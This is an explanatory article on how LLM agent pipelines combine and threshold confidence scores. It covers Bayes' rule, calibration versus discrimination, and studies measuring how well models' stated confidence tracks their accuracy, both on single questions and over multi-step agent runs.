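# Ad hoc confidence boosting in LLM agent pipelines and lessons from expert systems

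## Confidence scores in agent pipelines and the probability needed to judge them

An agent pipeline is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model (software that reads and writes text), gives it tools such as a search engine or a database, and handles its outputs. The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about these systems, complained that speakers at a conference held by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, kept using the word without defining it, until an employee offered "models using tools in a loop". Anthropic's guide for developers, *Building effective agents*, distinguishes workflows, where the developer's code fixes the order of the steps, from agents, where the model chooses the next step. The difference matters little for confidence scores, because in both cases ordinary code surrounds the model and has to do something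 with each answer.

Code that receives an answer from a model has roughly four options: act on the answer; gather more evidence first, for example by running another search; pass the question to a different model, usually a stronger and more expensive one; or stop and ask a person. Accepting every answer lets every error through, and asking a person about every answer defeats the purpose of automating, so developers want a number that sorts the answers. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) describes the simplest arrangement, a gate: answers that score above a threshold go ahead and the rest go to a human reviewer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) notes that model cascades, in which a cheap model tries first, use confidence in much the same way to decide when to pass a question to the next model.

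A single confidence score isn't enough to choose among all four options, though. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a score mixes uncertainty from an ambiguous request, which calls for a question to the user, with uncertainty from a missing fact, which calls for a search or a handover.

Suppose an agent can only act or ask a person. Let *w* be the loss from a wrong action and *a* the loss from asking, with no loss from a correct action. If the answer is right with probability *p*, acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *w*, which is less than *a* whenever *p* is above the threshold 1 − *a*/*w*. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives this rule and works with the case where an error is four times as bad as a question, which puts the threshold at 0.75. The rule requires *p* to be a real probability. The paper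 also shows that a score that is 0.1 too high does the same damage as a threshold set 0.1 too low.

### The route of a score through a pipeline

Between the model's answer and the program's decision, a score can pass through six steps:

1. The model states how likely its answer is to be right. This is its stated confidence, which papers often call verbalised confidence.
2. The program adds boosts and subtracts penalties, fixed amounts that a developer chose in advance for conditions such as "a search found support".
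3. It pools the score with others, from repeated runs or from different models.
4. It passes the result to later steps, which build on the answer.
5. It trims the score to a cap, the highest value it allows, or lifts it to a floor, the lowest.
6. It compares the score with a threshold and acts.

Few pipelines have all six, and the order varies. The method in *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) has three. The model scores each piece of information it would use, the program averages those scores, and it answers only if the average reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold at 0.90 after trying values from 0.50 upwards.

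In a hypothetical invoice-screening program, a model assigns a confidence of 0.70 to the claim that the company has already paid an invoice. The program adds 0.15 because a ledger search found the same amount and subtracts 0.05 because the scan is blurred. It then averages the resulting 0.80 with a second model's 0.90 to get 0.85. The next step, which drafts rejection letters, adds another 0.15 because the supplier's name also matches, then caps the total of 1.00 at 0.95. Because this is above the threshold of 0.90, the program sends the letter without human review.

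Each adjustment sounds reasonable, but no step checks whether the company had actually paid 95 of every 100 invoices that end up with a score of 0.95.

MYCIN was a medical expert system of the 1970s, a program that applied if-then rules taken from specialists. Like an agent pipeline, it had to combine many uncertain clues, and it did so using hand-made numbers called certainty factors. Its creators, Shortliffe and Buchanan, defended these numbers by showing that the system performed as well as experts, but they never said precisely what the numbers meant. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013), first circulated in the 1980s, sought to define them precisely.

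### Probability, odds and evidence

Judging any of these steps requires a standard for what the score should be, and probability provides one. A probability is a number from 0 to 1. A probability of 0.8 can mean a frequency (the claim holds in 80 of 100 such cases) or a degree of belief, and the arithmetic is the same either way. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability.

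The probability of a hypothesis before some piece of evidence comes in is its prior, and the probability afterwards is its posterior. What links them is the likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule then takes a very short form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

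In the invoice example, suppose the company has already paid 20% of the invoices that reach the program, so the prior is 0.2 and the prior odds are 0.25. If the ledger search finds a matching amount for 80% of the paid invoices and 10% of the unpaid ones, the likelihood ratio is 8. After a match, the odds are 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the probability that the invoice has been paid is 2/3, or about 0.67. Counting gives the same result. Among 1,000 invoices, the 200 paid ones produce 160 matches and the 800 unpaid ones produce 80, so 160 of the 240 matches, or two thirds, are for paid invoices.

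The denominator of that ratio is easy to forget. If the search finds a match for 80% of paid invoices and also for 80% of unpaid ones, the ratio is 1 and a match is no evidence that an invoice was paid. A developer who looks only at the paid invoices may well think a match justifies a large boost.

The prior is just as easy to forget. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the example of a randomly chosen American alive at the start of 2000, whose probability of dying that year was about 0.009. Learning that this person was 75 or older multiplies the odds of death by about ten, which is strong evidence by most standards, but the probability still rises only to 0.082. The entry distinguishes incremental evidence, the change in belief that a fact brings about, from total evidence, the resulting level of belief. In a pipeline, the model's 0.70 is a level of belief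 and a boost of 0.15 is supposed to represent a change in belief, but the program adds them as if they were the same kind of quantity.

Adding is legitimate with the logarithm of the odds, or log odds, because it turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into a sum. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The invoice starts at −2 bits and the match contributes 3 bits, so the result is 1 bit, which is odds of 2 again. An explainer on the web forum LessWrong, *odds technical explanation*, treats the shift in log odds as the strength of the evidence. On the probability scale, the shift from the same evidence depends on the prior. Those 3 bits raise a prior of 0.2 by 0.47, but they raise a prior of 0.9 by less than 0.09, to 0.986.

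### Calibration and discrimination

Bayes' rule gives the right posterior only if someone knows the prior and the likelihood ratio, and pipeline developers seldom do. They can, however, collect confidence scores and compare them with which answers turned out to be right.

The first is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct, and likewise for every other value. Since a score can take endlessly many values and a test set is finite, researchers group the answers into bins by confidence. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring its sign. Averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it, gives the expected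 calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Zero is best. The figure is somewhat sensitive to the number of bins and where their edges fall, and Lin and colleagues warn that these choices can change which method scores best.

Discrimination is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. The common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Because AUROC depends only on how the answers rank, a model could inflate all its confidences by the same amount and keep the same AUROC, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) observe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. A boost that every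 answer receives therefore can't help a pipeline tell right answers from wrong ones.

A score can be perfectly calibrated and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model gets 81% of its answers right and the program gives every answer a score of 0.81, all the answers fall in one bin, where accuracy equals confidence, so the ECE is 0. But every right answer ties with every wrong one, and since a tie counts as half, the AUROC is 0.5. Any threshold either accepts every answer, including the errors, as 0.80 does, or rejects every answer, as 0.90 does.

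It is harder to get a good Brier score by always stating the same probability. The meteorologist Glenn Brier wanted a way to grade weather forecasts that forecasters could not exploit by hedging. For right-or-wrong answers, the score is now usually defined as the average of (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is *p*, the expected score for stating *q* is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they actually believe.

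Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, illustrates the score with ten forecasts, where rain fell on three occasions. A forecaster who always gave 0.3 would score 0.42, while the actual forecasts, which varied with the weather, scored 0.19. (His original version also counts the "no rain" column, so it runs from 0 to 2 and its figures are twice the modern ones.) The constant forecast was perfectly calibrated on those occasions and still did much worse. Allan Murphy later showed that the Brier score equals a calibration error, minus a term called resolution, plus a term that depends only on how often the event happens. Resolution is higher when forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones, and a constant forecast has none, which is why it scored worse.

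Alves and Vermeersch measured all of this on one set of answers. They had a small open model, Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, answer 10,705 questions, nearly all from a reading-comprehension test, and computed several confidence scores for its answers. The last column below gives the share of answers a gate could accept while keeping at least 90% of those answers correct. The constant's entries in the last two columns follow from the definitions.

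| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accepted at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant equal to average accuracy | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0% |
| Same model grading the answer in a separate call | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 71.8% |
| Small classifier reading the model's internal state | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 85.5% |

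Someone who looked only at the ECE column would choose the stated confidence over the classifier and end up with a gate that lets no answers through. The stated confidence took only eight distinct values across those answers and stayed close to the average accuracy, so it behaved much like the constant. The classifier, which Alves and Vermeersch had trained on answers marked right or wrong, was badly calibrated because its scores were too low. A simple rescaling cut its ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing the ranking of the answers, but such a rescaling can't supply a ranking that a score lacks.

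The 0.57 may not carry over to other models, since this one is tiny by current standards and larger models may well describe their own reliability better. For any model, though, a low ECE is compatible with no discrimination between correct and incorrect outputs. Anyone who reports only that a pipeline's scores are "well calibrated" has therefore left out the discrimination that a threshold needs.

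An average can still be enough for deciding which of two sources to trust in general. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026), eight models could either answer each of 2,000 trivia questions themselves or request a designated expert model's answer for a score penalty. 	Letting an outside rule choose the option with the higher expected score, based on the model's confidence for each question, gained 0.180 to 0.273 points per question over the models' own choices. The gain was 0.185 to 0.276 when the rule instead used the model's average accuracy on an earlier set of questions, so asking the models how sure they were about each question added nothing.

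## How well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy on single questions

Other experiments have found a closer match between stated confidence and accuracy than You and colleagues did. Much depends on how a program prompts the model for its confidence, because the model writes a number such as "85" as it writes any other text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

### Ways of asking, and two other signals

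The simplest way to get a model's stated confidence is to ask for an answer and a percentage in one reply. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes asking for confidence separately, after the answer, as an integer from 0 to 100 with no other text. The prompt defines confidence as how likely the answer is to be correct, then adds that 70 means "moderately confident". People can feel moderately confident when they think the likelihood is 55% or 80%, so a model that reports 70 whenever it is moderately confident may not be reporting how likely its answer is to be correct.

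A program can also ask the model for a phrase such as "likely" and convert it to a number. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried two conversions in *Just Ask for Calibration*. One used the probabilities that 123 people in a social media survey attached to each phrase, and the other used the model's accuracy when it chose that phrase on a separate set of questions. They also asked the model for several guesses with a probability for each, because psychologists had found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Such probabilities aren't guaranteed to be coherent, and *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work in which they often added up to more than 1.

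It also matters whether the model states its confidence straight after the answer or after a written chain of reasoning. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, added two variants. In one, the model gives a confidence for each step of its reasoning and the program multiplies these numbers, so ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60. In the other, the program opens a fresh session, shows the model its own answer as a "possible answer" and prompts it for the probability that the answer is correct.

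Token probabilities are a different signal from stated confidence. At each position, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording. "Washington" and "George Washington" therefore split the probability of a single answer. A false sentence can also get a high probability because its words follow each other naturally, as in Xiong and colleagues' example that chocolate milk comes from brown cows. These probabilities aren't available for many commercial models.

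Measuring agreement among repeated samples requires no such access. The program sends the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and counts how often the same answer comes back. Four matching answers out of five give a confidence of 0.8. This takes five calls instead of one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time still gets a confidence of 1.0.

### The experiments of 2022 and 2023

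*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, reports mainly on signals other than stated confidence. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and measured the probability each model assigned to each option's letter. These probabilities were well calibrated, more so in larger models, but replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration.

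They then asked the models whether their own answers were true and read the probability of the "True" option. This probability was poorly calibrated and hovered around 50% when the prompt had no worked examples, but it was reasonably calibrated with 20. In a third experiment, they trained an extra output to predict, before the model answered, whether it would get a question right. This reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia, which it was trained on, but only 0.606 on a story-completion test. They also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage, but did not pursue it after seeing no major gains in early experiments.

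Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence as a percentage. They used about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each labelled with the model's actual accuracy on problems of that type. On new questions with several correct answers, the trained model's percentages had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), against 0.341 for a constant chosen from the training data. On multiplication and division, they scored 0.155, no better than the constant's 0.153, while the token probability of the answer scored 0.104. Training made the percentages informative, but how much it helped depended on the new task.

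Most developers use a finished chat model and simply ask. Tian and colleagues tested five such models on trivia (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions designed to trigger common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). For GPT-4, the expected calibration errors were:

| Signal | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated confidence, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
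| Stated confidence, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence does better in every column. Tian and colleagues had to estimate the models' own probabilities from ten samples, so the comparison is with sample agreement, although later papers often cite it as showing that stated confidence is better than the model's own probabilities. Stated confidence improved calibration much more than discrimination. For GPT-4 on SciQ, their measure of how well accuracy holds up as a system answers only its most confident questions barely changed, at 0.820 for agreement, 0.843 for one stated guess and 0.815 for four. Claude 1, an early Anthropic model, was an exception on calibration, with an error on SciQ of 0.265 for one stated guess and 0.216 for agreement.

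Xiong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion after testing five models on eight datasets, many of them reasoning tasks. GPT-4 did best, with an average ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.627. GPT-3 had an ECE of 0.52 and an AUROC of 0.513, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it stated 100% confidence every time and got 93.6% right, so its ECE was only 0.064.

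With GPT-3.5, counting agreement among five samples raised the AUROC on GSM8K from 0.548 to 0.927, but on professional law questions only from 0.522 to 0.656. The difference may be because arithmetic slips tend to vary from sample to sample, whereas a wrong belief about the law may well produce the same answer each time. In the comparison that Xiong and colleagues highlight, methods with access to token probabilities did only modestly better than those without, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522.

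### Round numbers and training on human preferences

In Xiong and colleagues' data, most stated values were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%. They suggested that models imitate how people talk about confidence. Three years later, Dai and Wang (2026) found that models still relied on a few values. *Beyond 0–100* asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to give their confidence as an integer from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used between 15 and 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. GPT-5.2 gave 95 in 42% of cases and was right in 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those.

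Despite this crowding, stated confidence still ranks correct answers above wrong ones to some extent. Dai and Wang report AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.88, with GPT-5.2 highest, compared with GPT-4's average of 0.627 in Xiong and colleagues' tests. Gemini's 0.79 is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Its overall accuracy was 78%, so the answers it marked 100 were hardly more accurate than average. Pooling all its answers would give an AUROC of at most about 0.57. Averaging over three datasets may explain part of the gap.

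Changing the confidence scale helped a little. Every model scored higher with a scale from 0 to 20 than with the usual 0 to 100 on a measure of how much of the available information about correctness its confidence captures. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 still left the models' confidence ratings clustered near the top.

Part of the overconfidence seems to come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. This concentrates probability on the favoured answer, regardless of how often it is correct. Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Kadavath and colleagues found the same in their own models, but flattening the probabilities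 by adjusting a single setting largely corrected the problem on three tests.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which such training pushed stated confidence numbers further towards certainty. This may be because people prefer assured answers. Another incentive, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a score. They also cite evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, which is a reason to try the fresh session described above.

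A model can have better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* found well-calibrated information about accuracy in models' internal states, but along a direction almost unrelated to the one that governs the stated number. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence to a small group of internal components that respond little to whether the answer is correct. Adjusting ten of them improved calibration considerably. Similarly, Alves and Vermeersch's classifier separated right from wrong answers far better than the model's stated confidence did. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximal confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a bare percentage, and that the spread of their token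 probabilities is a much better guide to correctness.

The gap between stated confidence and token probabilities is smaller in larger models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in GPT-4o and two Llama models and found similar calibration errors, though stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated. However, token probabilities were at a disadvantage because the models reasoned in writing before answering. Once a model has written "the answer should be C", it is almost certain to give C as its final answer, whether or not C is right. In a pipeline where models reason first, the probability of the final token therefore measures little more than whether the model will repeat the answer it has already written.

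### Measurements on recent models

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results most favourable to stated confidence. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some questions required exact arithmetic or picturing a physical scene, some asked for a particular word in a famous book, and some asked about things only someone present could know, such as the colour of a Madrid kiosk on a given day. The prompt explained that the right confidence for a blind guess among four options was 25.

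Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shared the best Brier score, 0.103. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, although it was one of the newest Google models in the test. Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence levels and clearly tended to give higher confidence to its right answers. Its stated confidence was, if anything, too low on all four types of question.

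A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105 (lower is better), which the researchers take as a sign that the best models can match people. But the score also depends on accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of questions right against the volunteer's 70.5%. Gemini would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time, and its actual confidence levels improved on that by 28%. The volunteer would have scored 0.208 by always stating 70.5%, and their actual confidence levels halved that. The volunteer therefore had a better sense than Gemini of which answers to doubt, though one person's result is weak evidence about people in general.

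Michael and colleagues tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 and found the familiar overconfidence, with an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. They also built a test, LifeEval, whose difficulty they could adjust without changing the subject. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. The models were overconfident for the one-year range, stating 34.2% on average when the true figure was 9.6%, but underconfident for the 20-year range, stating 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

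Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It can arise without vanity. If stated confidence responds only weakly to difficulty, it will be too high where accuracy is low and too low where accuracy is high. An average overconfidence of nine points therefore depends as much on the mix of questions as on the models.

Longer reasoning appears to improve calibration. On LifeEval, the five models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for six chat models. Their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, against 0.48 for the chat models. They also gave round numbers less often, with multiples of 5 making up 61% of their values, compared with 91%. The chat group included some small and old models, which exaggerates the contrast. But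 DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had an ECE of 0.031, against 0.124 for its chat model V3, and no chat model beat any reasoning model.

The GPT-5 results in *ConfidenceBench* are a cleaner test, because the same model ran at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard level, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort. Better calibration may not make a model better at knowing when to decline a question. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite *AbstentionBench*, a 2025 test with unanswerable questions, where training for reasoning could make models worse at abstaining.

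The form of the question can matter as much as the model. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model on scenarios where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, in 27% when it could abstain, and in 80% when it had to give a number. When giving a number, it tended to pick 5, the top of the scale. A designer who has a pipeline ask for numbers because they are easy to add may therefore be choosing the least reliable form. However, this is one study of one model, and Tian and colleagues had earlier found that numbers worked as well as phrases or better.

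Such conditions can greatly change how well calibrated a model appears. Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for first place in *ConfidenceBench*, but its ECE of 0.15 was the second worst of six in Dai and Wang's study. The two studies used different questions and prompts, and only one specified what confidence the model should report for a blind guess.

None of these studies covers the models of autumn 2026. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked developers' reports and model cards for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did include calibration figures.

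The closest measure for newer models is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge by the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It measures how often models guess when they do not know, not how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. A model can also get a low rate by declining nearly every question, and the lowest rate on the firm's earlier ranking, 1%, belonged to a model with one billion parameters.

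The net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, guards against that. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, which together with its 11% rate implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and mostly declined the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong. Carbon was therefore right on about 93% of the questions it answered, and Fable 5.1 on about 76%. These net scores are a large improvement on November 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test and the best models scored only slightly above zero. The results are useful for a pipeline that lets the model decline, but they don't show how accurate a stated confidence of "0.85" is before a pipeline adds 0.10 to it.

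### What arithmetic on the number can assume

In Dai and Wang's tests, GPT-5.2's answers with a stated confidence of 95% were correct 85% of the time, so the odds of a correct answer were less than 6 to 1 rather than the stated 19 to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers with a stated confidence of 100% were correct 79% of the time. A program that accepts any answer with a stated confidence of at least 90% would accept all of these. If it put the same question to both models and kept the answer with the higher stated confidence, it would often choose the less reliable one.

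Small differences in confidence within one model are no safer to rely on. When a model mostly uses three values, 0.05 is often just the gap between two of them and may carry no information about correctness. A good AUROC doesn't show that such a gap is informative, because the score can come entirely from answers marked 0.95 being right more often than answers marked 0.60. A developer can check by counting how often answers marked 0.90 and 0.95 are right. If the true accuracies are 85% and 90%, this takes about 350 answers at each value just for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

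A correction found on one task does not carry over to the next. The models' stated confidence was about 25 points too high on the hardest LifeEval questions and about 11 points too low on the easiest. Applying the same penalty or boost to every question would have made calibration worse for one of these groups.

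## How stated confidence changes when models use tools and take many steps

When a model answers a trivia question, its stated confidence can only refer to that answer. When an agent fixing a software bug states a confidence of 0.85, it might mean the edit it has just made or the whole repair. The program running the agent also has to decide whether to let it continue long before anyone knows whether the repair worked.

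Lin and colleagues reviewed 120 papers on the subject and sorted them by the source of the uncertainty, how a method estimates or uses it, and the pipeline stage where it applies. Agents face the ambiguous requests and missing facts that can also spoil a single answer, plus three other sources of uncertainty: unreliable tools, early errors that later steps build on, and unfounded claims from other agents. If a search engine returns contradictory pages, for example, checking another source might help, but asking the user to clarify the request won't.

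Accurate confidence at every step doesn't guarantee accurate confidence in the whole task. In an example from the same review, an agent has to complete two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. It states 0.5 for each, so it is perfectly calibrated on both. If both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task never succeeds. Multiplying the two confidences gives 0.25 in both cases. Researchers therefore have to compare an agent's confidence in a task with the outcome of the whole task to find out whether that confidence is accurate.

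### Searching the web and running code

Tools can raise or lower a model's stated confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with a search tool and with a Python interpreter. For each tool, it compared the model without the tool, the model prompted to use it, and a version trained to use it by reinforcement learning. The search questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and HotpotQA, where an answer requires facts from several articles. The questions for the Python interpreter came from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and MATH-500, a broader set of math problems. The table gives average confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong, so lower is better.

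| Questions | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (code) | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and a page that shares words with the question can seem to support an answer even when it doesn't answer the question. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. They also tested search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so the subject may account for some of the difference. Even the lowest figure in the table, 0.859, is the average confidence in answers that were all wrong.

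They then trained search agents to state their confidence more accurately. An existing method gives the model one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared error of its stated confidence. Under that rule, right and wrong answers both earn zero when the stated confidence is 0, so answering wrongly with low confidence is a fairly safe strategy. In the 3-billion-parameter model, this reward brought the ECE on Natural Questions down to 0.091, but accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%.

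The paper's own reward gives every right answer at least one point and every wrong answer at most zero, then adjusts for confidence. With it, accuracy rose slightly to 45.5% and the ECE fell from 0.528 to 0.303. On a test of factual questions that the model had not trained on, the ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.192 and the AUROC rose from 0.702 to 0.763. The method also helped agents that run code, though they remained worse calibrated than the search agents. All the models had between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond to tools differently.

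### Confidence over the course of a run

Lin and colleagues propose asking the agent after every step how likely the whole task is to succeed, then scoring these estimates against the final outcome. Errors can cancel out in a single average, so they also report the average stated probability minus the actual success rate for each stage of the run. They compare the agent's forecasts with a baseline formula that uses only the number of steps taken so far.

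On 300 HotpotQA questions, Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores that allows up to 50 steps, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts went from 12 points too low in the first ten steps to 42 points too high in the last ten, and Llama 3.1 8B's went from 30 points too high to 83. Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident throughout on the HotpotQA questions, and more so late in its runs, though this is based on only 13 late forecasts. Overconfidence grows partly because successful runs end early. The runs still going at step 45 are mostly failing, and the agents don't lower their forecasts enough to reflect that.

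The next table shows how well three signals separated successful runs from failed ones, measured by AUROC.

| Signal | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability of success | 0.591 | 0.533 | 0.293 |
| Product of the step confidences so far | 0.630 | 0.732 | 0.662 |
| Number of steps taken | 0.562 | 0.755 | 0.768 |

In ALFWorld, counting steps worked better than asking the agent how confident it was. Llama's score of 0.293 is well below chance, so a program that used its forecasts would have done worse than one that ignored them. The product of step confidences may do well partly because it shrinks with every step and so also reflects the number of steps. On HotpotQA, the difference in performance between Qwen's stated probability and the step count was too small to be conclusive. Gemini's stated probability ranked runs better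 than the step count did, but its runs were so short and uniform that counting steps was useless.

Training can improve an agent's forecasts of its own success, but simple measures such as the step count can predict the outcome about as well. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to match its confidence at each step to the final outcome. Across three simulated environments, the AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 0.79 to 0.86. When Hathidara removed the influence of both, the trained confidence still had some predictive value, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.81. The agent had mostly learned which tasks were too hard for it, and was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

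A program that checks an agent's confidence only at the end of a run would catch early errors too late to save the run. Lin and colleagues found the first wrong step in each run using ALFWorld's planner, which computes the distance to the goal. On average, that step came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama, and both models' average confidence in it was about 0.85. The agents later recovered from the error in roughly six out of ten of these runs, but no more than one in ten succeeded, because the agents had used too many of their 50 steps on repairs.

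### Before, during and after a coding task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared all three moments on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that requires changes to real software projects. A separate copy of the model that did the work estimated the chance of success. It could read the project's files but not run the tests. Each cell below gives the average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets.

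| Time of estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After, asked if the change is correct | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After, asked to find bugs first | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
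| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

For all three models, the estimate made before any code existed separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary review of the finished work, although with 100 tasks the differences are within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. Confidence also fell halfway through, but by similar amounts in successful and failed runs, so the drop didn't help tell them apart.

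Asking the models to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all of them. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates almost equally for correct changes (by 0.11) and incorrect ones (by 0.12), so its average estimate improved but it was no better at ranking correct changes above incorrect ones. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for incorrect changes than for correct ones, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either.

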